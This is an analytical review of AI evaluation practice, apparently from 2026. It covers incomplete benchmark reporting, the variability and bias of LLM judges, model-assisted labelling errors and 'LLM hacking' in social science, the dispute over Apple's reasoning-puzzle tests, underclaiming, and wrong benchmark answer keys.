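Using all the available benchmarks instead of a curated set of ten gave somewhat better predictions of how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation. The average rank correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for models with at least three scores in the curated set. Weighting the benchmarks equally worked just as well as weighting them by similarity. When the researchers removed 38 benchmarks on which developers had used conflicting settings, the gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

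The method cannot recover what developers chose not to report. Lin and Lin warn that the missing scores may follow a different pattern from the published ones. When they hid scores from a nearly complete set of results, the comparisons worsened more if the hiding depended on the scores than if it was random.

### What release reports test

Even the published scores may not support a fair comparison, because developers often take their rivals' scores from elsewhere. Türkoğlu reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, drawn at random from 64 linked in the documentation of a widely used software library. The developers had rerun the rival models under one set-up in only eight. In 22, some or all of the rivals' scores came from other reports, where the prompts and scoring rules may have differed. Eight of the 40 reports included an evaluation by an outside party.

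The reports also attributed improvements to particular design choices, often without testing them. Twenty-eight of the 40 reports presented at least one part of the model's design or training as new, making 73 such claims in total.

| Evidence for the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with and without the new part, with equal model size and training data | 19 | 26% |
| Comparison in which other things changed too | 20 | 27% |
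| No comparison | 34 | 47% |

A new model may beat its predecessor because of better data, longer training or the advertised invention, and comparing the finished models cannot separate these causes. Four reports tested every claim they made. The LongCat-Flash report accounts for nine of the untested claims, so the share of untested claims depends somewhat on how finely authors divide their contributions.

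Only four of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run or gave the variation between runs, and none of the 26 published since 2024 did. This is understandable because a second run is expensive, but readers can't tell how much of a small improvement came from a favorable random seed.

These counts are provisional because no person checked the classifications. Two language models read the reports and classified the claims, and a third decided the 33 of 73 claims on which they disagreed. Software checked that each quotation was genuine. The sample excludes models with no linked paper, which are likely to be the least well documented.

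Türkoğlu doesn't expect every developer to pay for controlled experiments, but asks them at least to say when a claim is untested, a result comes from one run, or a rival's score is copied. None of this requires extra computing, but a claim marked as untested looks weaker than an unlabeled one, so a developer who follows the rule when competitors don't is at a disadvantage. Oh reaches the same conclusion about "state of the art" and therefore wants conferences to ask every author whether the wording matches the evidence.

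## Language models as judges and annotators

A developer's claim that its model writes better summaries or gives more helpful advice than a rival usually can't be checked against an answer key, so many evaluators use a language model to grade the outputs. The design of this LLM judge is one more choice that affects the score.

Social scientists use language models in a similar way, to label speeches, tweets and news articles that research assistants used to label by hand. Choices that make a model a poor judge can lead to false beliefs about a system, such as that one chatbot is better than another. When the same kinds of choices make a model a poor annotator, people can come to believe false things about the world, such as that one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's.

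### Setting up a judge

An evaluator chooses the judge model and writes its instructions, which may list criteria, supply a reference answer or ask for reasons before the verdict. In single scoring, the judge rates one answer at a time, so the evaluator also chooses a rating scale. In pairwise scoring, the judge picks the better of two answers. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so careful evaluators show each pair in both orders and then have to decide how to combine verdicts that disagree.

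Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 120 judge designs for rating how positive or toxic a sentence is. The designs combined ten models, three levels of detail in the prompt and four rating scales. On a common scale from 1 to 7, a design's average rating typically differed from the human average by 0.11 points, but changing the rating scale alone moved the average by up to 0.93 points. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because they treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range.

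The same researchers tested how accurately 60 judge designs graded answers to 600 difficult questions against the known solutions. The judges averaged 96.5 percent accuracy, partly because in 553 of the 600 cases the researchers had defined the correct grade as the one that at least 90 percent of the designs gave. The judges differed more in the direction of their mistakes. Switching the judge model changed the share of errors that favoured the graded answer by up to 56.1 percentage points. An average design made only about 21 errors, however, so a shift of that size involves roughly a dozen verdicts.

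### Rerunning and rewording the Arena-Hard judge

Arena-Hard, a pairwise benchmark made from difficult Chatbot Arena prompts, was the subject of a more controlled experiment in October 2026. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, held 500 prompts and two models' answers fixed and changed only the judge. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the answers of GPT-4.1 mini with those of o3-mini under eight setups, which combined three choices:

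- Arena-Hard's usual criteria, or criteria that put accuracy first
- reasons before the verdict, or the verdict alone
- no description of the task, or a line describing it as coding assistance

Yorke ran each setup at least twice, at temperature 0 and on one fixed version of GPT-4.1. The judge saw every pair in both orders and chose from five verdicts, which Yorke coded from −2 to 2 and averaged. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, zero as a tie and a negative average as a loss. The overall score runs from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 means the two models are equal.

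| Judge setup | Score of GPT-4.1 mini | Outcomes that change on a rerun | Outcomes that differ from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description added | 53.9 | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 19.3% | 26.9% |
| Verdict alone | 49.4 | 5.6% | 41.6% |
| Accuracy first, verdict alone | 49.5 | 2.0% | 46.6% |

Rerunning the default setup changed the outcome on about a fifth of the prompts but moved the score by only about a point, because the changes largely cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the outcome shifted towards GPT-4.1 mini on 56 prompts and towards o3-mini on 49. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2 percent of the prompts.

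Yorke isolated the effect of new instructions by subtracting the average rerun rate of the two setups from the difference between them. For the accuracy-first criteria, that leaves 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3)/2, or about 6.7 percentage points. For the verdict alone, it leaves 28.2 points. Ordinary variation between runs therefore accounts for most of the apparent effect of the accuracy-first criteria, but less than half of the effect of dropping the reasons.

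When the judge gave no reasons, it was much more consistent, but it called ties on 43.5 percent of the prompts instead of 18.5 percent, and GPT-4.1 mini's small lead disappeared. The missing reasons may not be the cause, because the shorter prompt also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and correct mistakes. Greater consistency also does not make the verdicts more accurate, and most of the prompts have no known answer to check them against. One programming prompt included three worked examples, and GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all of them while o3-mini's passed. Yet the default judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win in an earlier run, then reversed that verdict in a repeat three months later.

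Yorke also tried two other judge models, running each once, with somewhat different settings. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3 percent of the outcomes. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 3.97 points.

Someone who only wants to compare these two models can ignore most of the changes in individual verdicts, but the changes matter more to someone who trains a model on the verdicts or uses them to list a model's failures. Even the ranking can depend on the run when scores are close. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in three identical runs, so a developer who published only the best run would have gained four places.

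These rerun rates are probably higher than usual, because Yorke chose two models that were nearly equal. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 and found that between 0.13 and 9.7 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and benchmark. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same models held the top places in all ten runs.

Changing the judge affected the results more than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one, based mostly on developers' product tiers and public leaderboards. Twelve held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held with every judge that tested them, so rerunning one judge is a poor test of whether another would agree. The judges weren't necessarily wrong about the other seven, since the expectations could be wrong too, and all the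 judges contradicted two of them.

### What a choice of judge could be worth

A developer who can choose the judge can use these disagreements to get a better score. Messing estimated the possible gain using 4,676 Chatbot Arena battles that people had already voted on. Three language models judged the same battles under five prompts. Messing then calculated the expected gain from making 27 attempts (the number of private variants Meta had tested) and reporting only the best. The gains are in Elo points, the units of the Arena's ratings.

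| Who judges | Gain with about 163 battles per model | Projected gain with 3,464 battles per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Average of three judge models and five prompts | 32 | 7 |

A gain of 56 points would raise a model's expected win rate against an equally rated model from 50 to 58 percent. Adding battles removes most of the random variation in human votes but not the biases of a particular judge or prompt, so the gain with a single configuration falls only to 41 points. Averaging over judges and prompts evens out those biases, and it also raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0 to 72.5 percent when the judges used a five-point scale.

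The calculation treats the 27 attempts as independent, as if each used a newly drawn judge and prompt. That is plausible for a developer who runs an open benchmark in-house and can change the judge between attempts. If a leaderboard's operator imposes one judge, the scores of all 27 variants would reflect many of the same preferences, so the gain would probably be smaller than 56 points.

Messing also studied three judges on AILuminate, which tests whether chatbots' answers are safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 73 percent of the uncertainty in the average score. That figure includes cases where they disagreed only about particular answers or reacted differently to a prompt. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5 percent. The judges rated 94 percent of answers safe and disagreed mainly about the rest, so a safety claim based on this benchmark depends heavily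 on which judge rates a small number of borderline answers.

### Published improvements and what papers disclose

How large must a lead be before readers can expect it to hold with a different judge? Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, addressed this with 350,000 judgments, in which nine judge models marked answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. Each system was a model with a particular prompt. For n_i questions, n_j judges and n_r runs,

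error variance = σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i × n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i × n_j × n_r)

smallest detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

Here σ²_si measures how much the systems' relative scores vary between questions, and σ²_sj how much they vary between judges. The third term covers preferences that a judge shows only on certain questions, and the last covers variation between runs. The second term does not contain n_i, so adding questions cannot reduce the error from one judge's preference for a system. On MT-Bench, a benchmark that uses single scoring, using all 80 questions instead of 30 lowers the smallest detectable difference only from 0.63 to 0.54 points.

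Anand found 17 papers that claimed an improvement on MT-Bench. After conversion to the same scale, the median improvement was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54. Papers that used pairwise scoring did somewhat better. Their 53 claimed increases in win rate had a median of 7.0 percentage points, and 37 (70 percent) fell below a threshold of about 10 points.

An improvement below the threshold can still be real, but one judge is weak evidence for it. The threshold may also be too high for many of these papers, because they often compare a model with a slightly modified version of itself, and a judge that favours one will probably favour the other. Anand's choice of judges and instructions may have raised it too, since the nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and all used general marking instructions. Using MT-Bench's own instructions lowered the threshold only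 from 0.61 to 0.56 in a matched comparison with 30 questions, and 0.56 is still more than three times the median claim.

Pairwise scoring gave more reliable comparisons because judges agreed far more about which answer was better than about what score each deserved. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median claimed improvement. Researchers who always put their own model first could report an improvement that large from answer order alone.

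Readers often can't check for these problems. Anand drew a random sample of papers from 2024 to 2026 and used a language model to record what they disclosed. Of these papers, 227 used an LLM judge to compare systems.

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of test items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
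| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of answer order | 15.9% |

The last figure makes practice look worse than it is because it includes papers that use single scoring, which have no answer order to control. The figure for exact versions is also uncertain. A person who checked 30 papers without seeing the software's answers found a stated version in 73 percent of them, while the software found one in 53 percent. Their answers matched almost completely on whether the authors had repeated the evaluation.

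Repeating a judgment can make a judge look more consistent than it is if the answers are stored and reused. In Anand's experiment, 99.8 percent of the repeated judgments were at first identical because an intermediate service was returning stored answers instead of querying the judge again.

### Wrong conclusions about the world

When researchers use a model to label texts, the labels are an intermediate step. A political scientist might have a model mark each sentence in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The result is a claim about the parties, and readers may not realize that it depends on how well a language model can label the sentences.

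Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such claims go wrong. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, treating the result from the human labels as the truth.

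They distinguished four errors. A false positive is a significant difference that appears in the model's labels but not in the human labels, and a false negative is the reverse. When both sets of labels show a significant difference, the model's result has the wrong sign if the difference is in the opposite direction from the human one, and the wrong size if the direction is the same but the estimate is larger or smaller.

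| Source of labels | False positives | False negatives | Wrong sign | Average error in size | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77.1% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 41.5% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 40.5% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | – | 52.6% |

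The overall rate is half the sum of the first three columns. The common summary that one conclusion in three was wrong therefore assumes that half of all cases have a real difference. By this measure, the smallest models did hardly better than random labels. The larger ones missed fewer real differences, but even GPT-4o produced false positives in about 26 percent of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference. GPT-4o is now well behind the leading models, so current models may have lower rates.

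A model can label individual texts very accurately and still give a false result. Suppose two groups of 1,000 texts each contain 200 that criticise the government. A model labels the first group perfectly, but in the second it mistakes 50 neutral texts for criticism because they use an angry tone. Its overall accuracy is 97.5 percent, yet it finds criticism in 20 percent of one group and 25 percent of the other, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ .007) when the groups are in fact the same in this respect. Mistakes spread evenly over both groups would have distorted the comparison less. In one of Baumann and colleagues' tasks, some configurations reached 93 percent on a standard accuracy measure while half of the conclusions were wrong.

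### Choosing the labels to get a result

A researcher can also search for a configuration that gives the desired answer. Baumann and colleagues found that, by choosing one combination of model and prompt for each hypothesis, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no significant difference. Where there was a significant difference, the researcher could have hidden it in 98.1 percent of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3 percent.

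The abstract attributes this to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the percentages also depend on choosing among 18 models, which allows 90 to 126 combinations per task. A reviewer would have little reason to object to any of the seven best models, yet even when the choice was limited to those, a false positive was possible for 69.7 percent of the hypotheses and a false negative for 68.1 percent.

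This is close to what Simmons and colleagues simulated, with up to 72 analyses of one experiment. Baumann and colleagues distinguish it from p-hacking because the researcher manipulates the data, not the analysis. In the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card replies that the texts are the data and labelling them is part of the analysis, so this is p-hacking with a language model. Card's description fits the usual meaning of p-hacking.

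Rerunning the chosen configuration would usually reproduce the false result, but a different model may not make the same mistakes. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), six of the seven configurations that had produced a manipulated result did not produce one with the next eligible model.

### Human labels and statistical corrections

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to prevent accidental errors. The simplest was to discard the model's labels. With 100 human labels, this method gave false positives in about 10 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 38 percent when researchers used model labels alone or added human labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels, its overall error rate was about 20 percent, lower on average than that of any method that used a model.

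Two statistical corrections use both human and model labels. In design-based supervised learning, people label a random sample of the texts, and the method uses the model's mistakes on that sample to adjust the estimate for the whole collection. Confidence-driven inference has people label more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong, and adjusts the estimate for this unequal sampling. With as few as 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference reduced false positives to the intended 5 percent. However, the corrections raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply combining the labels.

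Some loss is unavoidable, because an honest estimate from few human labels has a wide margin of error. But Card was surprised that design-based supervised learning did slightly worse on average than using the same number of human labels alone, since in theory the model's extra information should help. Card suspected that a few unusual cases might be distorting the average.

### Are the human labels right?

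Card's main objection is that the human labels may be wrong. Annotators differ in skill, and a strong model could be more reliable than crowdworkers or students. When a model disagrees with the human labels, Baumann and colleagues count the disagreement against the model even if the model is right. They acknowledge that their rates could therefore be too high or too low.

They had tried to reduce the problem by removing texts on which annotators disagreed. This probably explains the perfect agreement scores on many of their tasks, which Card found hard to believe. But more than a dozen tasks had only one label per text, so they could not detect disagreement there. Removing disputed texts also leaves easier ones, on which models should make fewer mistakes than they would in ordinary research.

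Card's objection hardly affects the results on deliberate manipulation. For most hypotheses, some configurations showed a significant difference and others did not, so they cannot all be right, regardless of the human labels. Card agrees, noting that one could measure this variation without human labels.

The estimate of about one wrong conclusion in three is much less secure. It depends on the .05 threshold as well as on mistakes in the human labels. If the human labels give p = .04 and the model's labels give p = .06, the difference counts as an error, though the two results are nearly the same. Error rates were highest near the threshold, approaching 70 percent. Two careful teams of human annotators would sometimes disagree in this way too, so the error rate of a second human team would be a better baseline than zero.

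About half of the hypotheses came from splitting the texts automatically, for example by whether they contained a certain word. Card points out that such a word can influence the model's labels directly, which could make errors more common than in a study with a well-motivated hypothesis. Card would have made more use of Baumann and colleagues' random splits. Randomly split groups have no true difference between them, so the rate of false positives would not depend on whether the human labels were correct.

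The objection most weakens the comparison between human and model labels. Baumann and colleagues drew their samples of 100 or 1,000 human labels from the same labels that defined the truth, so every sampled label was correct by definition, though a sample could still be too small. If a social scientist collects 100 new human labels, some will be mistaken, and both statistical corrections would treat those mistakes as correct.

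## Puzzle tests of reasoning models: choices that understate ability

Evaluation choices can also make a model look weaker than it is, as likelihood scoring did for some chat models on multiple-choice tests. The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), reported that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 fail completely once a puzzle becomes hard enough. Newspapers presented the result as a warning about the limits of AI. Critics replied the same month that the test itself had caused many of the failures.

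### Four puzzles and a strict scoring rule

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles over public mathematics benchmarks because they could raise puzzle difficulty one step at a time, and because models may have seen the benchmark questions during training. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

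| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
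| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | By 30 blocks |

The models had to list every move. A program replayed the list and accepted the answer only if each move was legal and the last one reached the goal. The solution didn't have to be the shortest, but one illegal move among hundreds made the whole answer wrong. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

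On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, and on the hardest puzzles both kinds scored zero. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

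### How small errors produce a collapse

The scoring rule can make a steady decline look like a sudden collapse, much as exact match can make steady improvement look sudden in the debate over emergent abilities. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi in 18.2 percent of attempts. A model with an independent 0.9933 probability of getting each of the 255 moves right would have the same success rate. The table shows that model's success rate for other numbers of disks.

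| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

This imaginary model goes from usually succeeding to almost always failing as three or four disks are added, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. R1's success rate collapsed at nine disks, where the calculation predicts less than one success in 25 attempts.

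Shojaee and colleagues considered whether random sampling over long answers could explain the collapse, and rejected the idea after R1 failed even earlier, at eight disks, when run at temperature 0. But temperature 0 removes only the random sampling, and a model can still make occasional mistakes. Each number of disks also has only one starting position, so repeated runs at temperature 0 should give nearly the same answer. The failure at eight disks may therefore reflect little more than one answer.

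Another of their findings is harder to explain with a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve it made its first mistake before move 50. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for ten, so the model was failing on moves it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle. This supports the researchers' view that models apply a procedure inconsistently as the problem grows.

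They also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps, since they no longer had to discover them. The algorithm for Checker Jumping was much less helpful because it was a backtracking search, which tries possible moves and returns to an earlier position after a dead end. A model would have had to do that search in its own text, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it can follow a known list of moves.

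### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

The most widely discussed reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Lawsen says was written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen made three main criticisms.

The first concerned the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for n disks takes about 10 × (2^n − 1) tokens. A model limited to 64,000 tokens can fit the solution for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (about 82,000). Such a model could not answer the larger puzzles in the required form, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed them from the paper.

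However, the models had already failed at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes at most about 2,600 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment had put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse, but it assumed that models rewrote the complete list at every step of their reasoning. Commenters pointed out that they do not, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. Lawsen then argued that the models were choosing to stop early, and quoted a model's output about stopping "to avoid making this too long". This could explain some of the failures, but not the illegal moves. With eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues found the first mistake at around move 40 or 50, long before length became a problem.

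The second criticism was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The boat held three people in all the larger puzzles, and six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size under the rules. The original study counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure, which was a clear mistake, and the revised paper leaves out those sizes. Shojaee and colleagues replied that their finding still holds because most of the models were already failing at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. Lawsen also claimed that models had scored zero for correctly recognising impossible puzzles, but gave no examples of outputs in which a model recognised one.

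Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks instead of asking for the 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged not having the budget to run enough trials for a strong statistical test. The larger problem is that the new question measures a different ability. The recursive Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may remember it, and Shojaee and colleagues gave this as a reason for not allowing tools.

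A program is reasonable evidence that a model knows how to solve the puzzle, while a move list tests whether the model can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues measured the second ability but drew a conclusion about reasoning in general.

Lawsen noticed a smaller mismatch in Blocks World. The prompt specified the minimum sequence of moves, but the scoring program accepted any valid sequence. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions could have spent effort on a requirement the program didn't check. The prompt in the revised paper no longer contains the word "minimum".

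### Later tests of the same puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the disputed explanations on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials of each puzzle. To avoid long answers in the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the model the current position and asked for only a few moves at a time. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four or more disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

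This confirms part of the original finding and is good evidence against output length as the main cause. But it doesn't distinguish poor reasoning from accumulated slips. The model still had to get every move right across all the requests, so splitting up the answer would not help a model with a constant error rate. And with only ten trials, a model that failed every one could still have a true success rate of up to about 26 percent.

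The River Crossing results changed much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with puzzles with a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. It also solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a model only has to find one pattern and repeat it. With a four-person boat, one pair can ferry the other 99 across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. The puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat has few valid solutions and no such shortcut. The number of pairs, which Apple's graphs used to measure difficulty, was therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle was.

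*A model of errors in transformers* (January 2026) supports the idea of accumulated errors. It asked models for the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks numbered in random order so that a memorised answer would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the requested part got longer, and the decline fitted a formula for small random errors that build up. The paper takes this as evidence against a failure of reasoning. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy in advance and compares ways of dividing up the work, such as showing only the current position and asking for one move. Designs like this can test whether models make mistakes on single moves or lose track over a long sequence.

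The newest models' performance on these puzzles is less clear. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and still reported a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Both models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the study doesn't show whether or where the newer ones would fail.

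Results outside puzzles are strong evidence against a general barrier to reasoning. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents have since solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to run programs, and Apple's test excluded tools. These successes are compatible with the narrower finding that reasoning models in 2025 could not reliably write out hundreds of exact steps unaided.

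### Old failures cited as current ones

Even a sound negative result can mislead if people keep citing it after the models have improved. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current systems seem less capable than they are.

Bowman's main example was a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who added distracting sentences to a reading comprehension test called SQuAD. The sentences fooled the leading models but not people. Later papers cited the result as a weakness of "current deep learning systems", although newer models had already closed much of the gap.

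| Model | Year | Original test | First version with distractions | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

(The scores are F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, where 100 is perfect.)

Bowman also examined a random sample of ten language model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. On a test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96 percent. A reader of that year's research would therefore have compared the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Bowman accepted that careful analysis takes time and that older models make it easier to reproduce known effects. But he thought many of the BERT studies could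 have included a newer model with little extra work.

Understating a model's ability matters to people who want to limit the harm from AI as well as to its developers. Bowman argued that a company that sees a system working well will stop listening to researchers who insist it can't work, even when they are right about its biases. Society will also prepare poorly for stronger systems if researchers understate what existing ones can do.

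Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should identify the kind of model, state whether it is much weaker than the best available, and disclose whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. The Apple study tested models that were recent when it came out, so there was little to disclose about how they compared with the best available. Someone who cites it in late 2026 as evidence about current AI has much more to explain about that comparison.

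### Questions chosen because models failed them

The last part of Bowman's rule concerns tests that researchers build from a model's mistakes. If a model makes any errors, researchers can collect enough of them to make a test on which it scores zero. Similar models will also do badly, whatever their general ability. Careful human annotators would also score zero on a test made up of cases where they disagreed with the majority answer. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability.

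*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used a milder form of this selection. The benchmark, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants. An original question qualified only if five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, trying it four times each, made at least one error between them. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple and familiar, and that a failure would look absurd.

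One error in 20 attempts is a low bar for including a question. If each answer has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, at least one of the 20 will be wrong about a third of the time. Some questions therefore probably qualified because a model was unlucky (the winner's curse in reverse), and the same model would do better on a second attempt.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. This is strong evidence that they can handle most questions of a kind that had recently caused errors. It doesn't show how often they fail on easy questions in general, because the test excluded questions that all five earlier models had answered correctly every time. Their error rate on a random sample of easy questions would probably be lower than the 2 to 4 percent found here.

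The same five models averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants of a question. Some drop is inevitable under this rule, for the same reason that long move lists fail. A model with 97 percent accuracy and independent errors would get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time and 16 in a row right 61 percent of the time. The 85.8 percent figure is useful to someone automating a task that must work every time. But all five models solved every group when one success in four attempts was enough, so the figure is not evidence that they lack the underlying skills.

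News reports can easily confuse the two measures. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reported that "even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time". That model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a consistency score of 92.4 percent, so it was less than fully consistent on nearly 8 percent of the groups. At most about 4 percent of its single-try answers were wrong.

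The selection of questions could also affect comparisons between companies. Of the five models used to select them, two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If a company's new models share weaknesses with its old ones, the benchmark will be harder for companies whose models contributed more of the errors. A question could qualify because a single small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failed it, which would weaken this effect for the strongest models. Reporting separate scores by which model had failed each question would show how large the effect is.

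Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Citing the benchmark as evidence that models can't reason about simple problems would repeat the kind of mistake that Bowman described.

### Wrong answer keys

A model can also lose points for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. If 5 percent of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95 percent. The problem gets worse as models improve, because errors in the key account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong.

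Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. They first thought Astra had made mistakes on several problems, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied them, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50, and each uncorrected error would have lowered that score by two percentage points.

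The correction was necessary, but it is also a forking path. Checking the key only where a model disagrees with it can reveal correct answers marked wrong, but not wrong answers marked correct because the model and the expert made the same error. This kind of check therefore tends to raise the score. Experts who solved each problem independently before seeing any model's answer could find both kinds of marking error. Chandra and colleagues also made the key more flexible after the final runs, when they found that two prompts had left some conventions unspecified.

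Neither point gives much reason to doubt that Astra is very good at such problems. The answers were numbers that are hard to guess, so the model and an expert would seldom reach the same wrong answer by chance. The single run leaves more uncertainty, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 89 to nearly 100 percent. No other agent solved the one problem that Astra missed. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution involved a play on the terms in the question.

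The physics results also include a case that justified Lawsen's concern about output limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed four problems when it had web access, and on one of them it repeatedly reached the maximum output length without giving a valid answer. It solved that problem when tested without web access.

Chandra and colleagues noticed that their pass rates were higher than those on some other physics benchmarks, even though their own problems seemed more advanced. They cite recent work suggesting that inaccurate evaluation affects some of those benchmarks, but leave the cause of the difference open.

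### Replications that fail by choice

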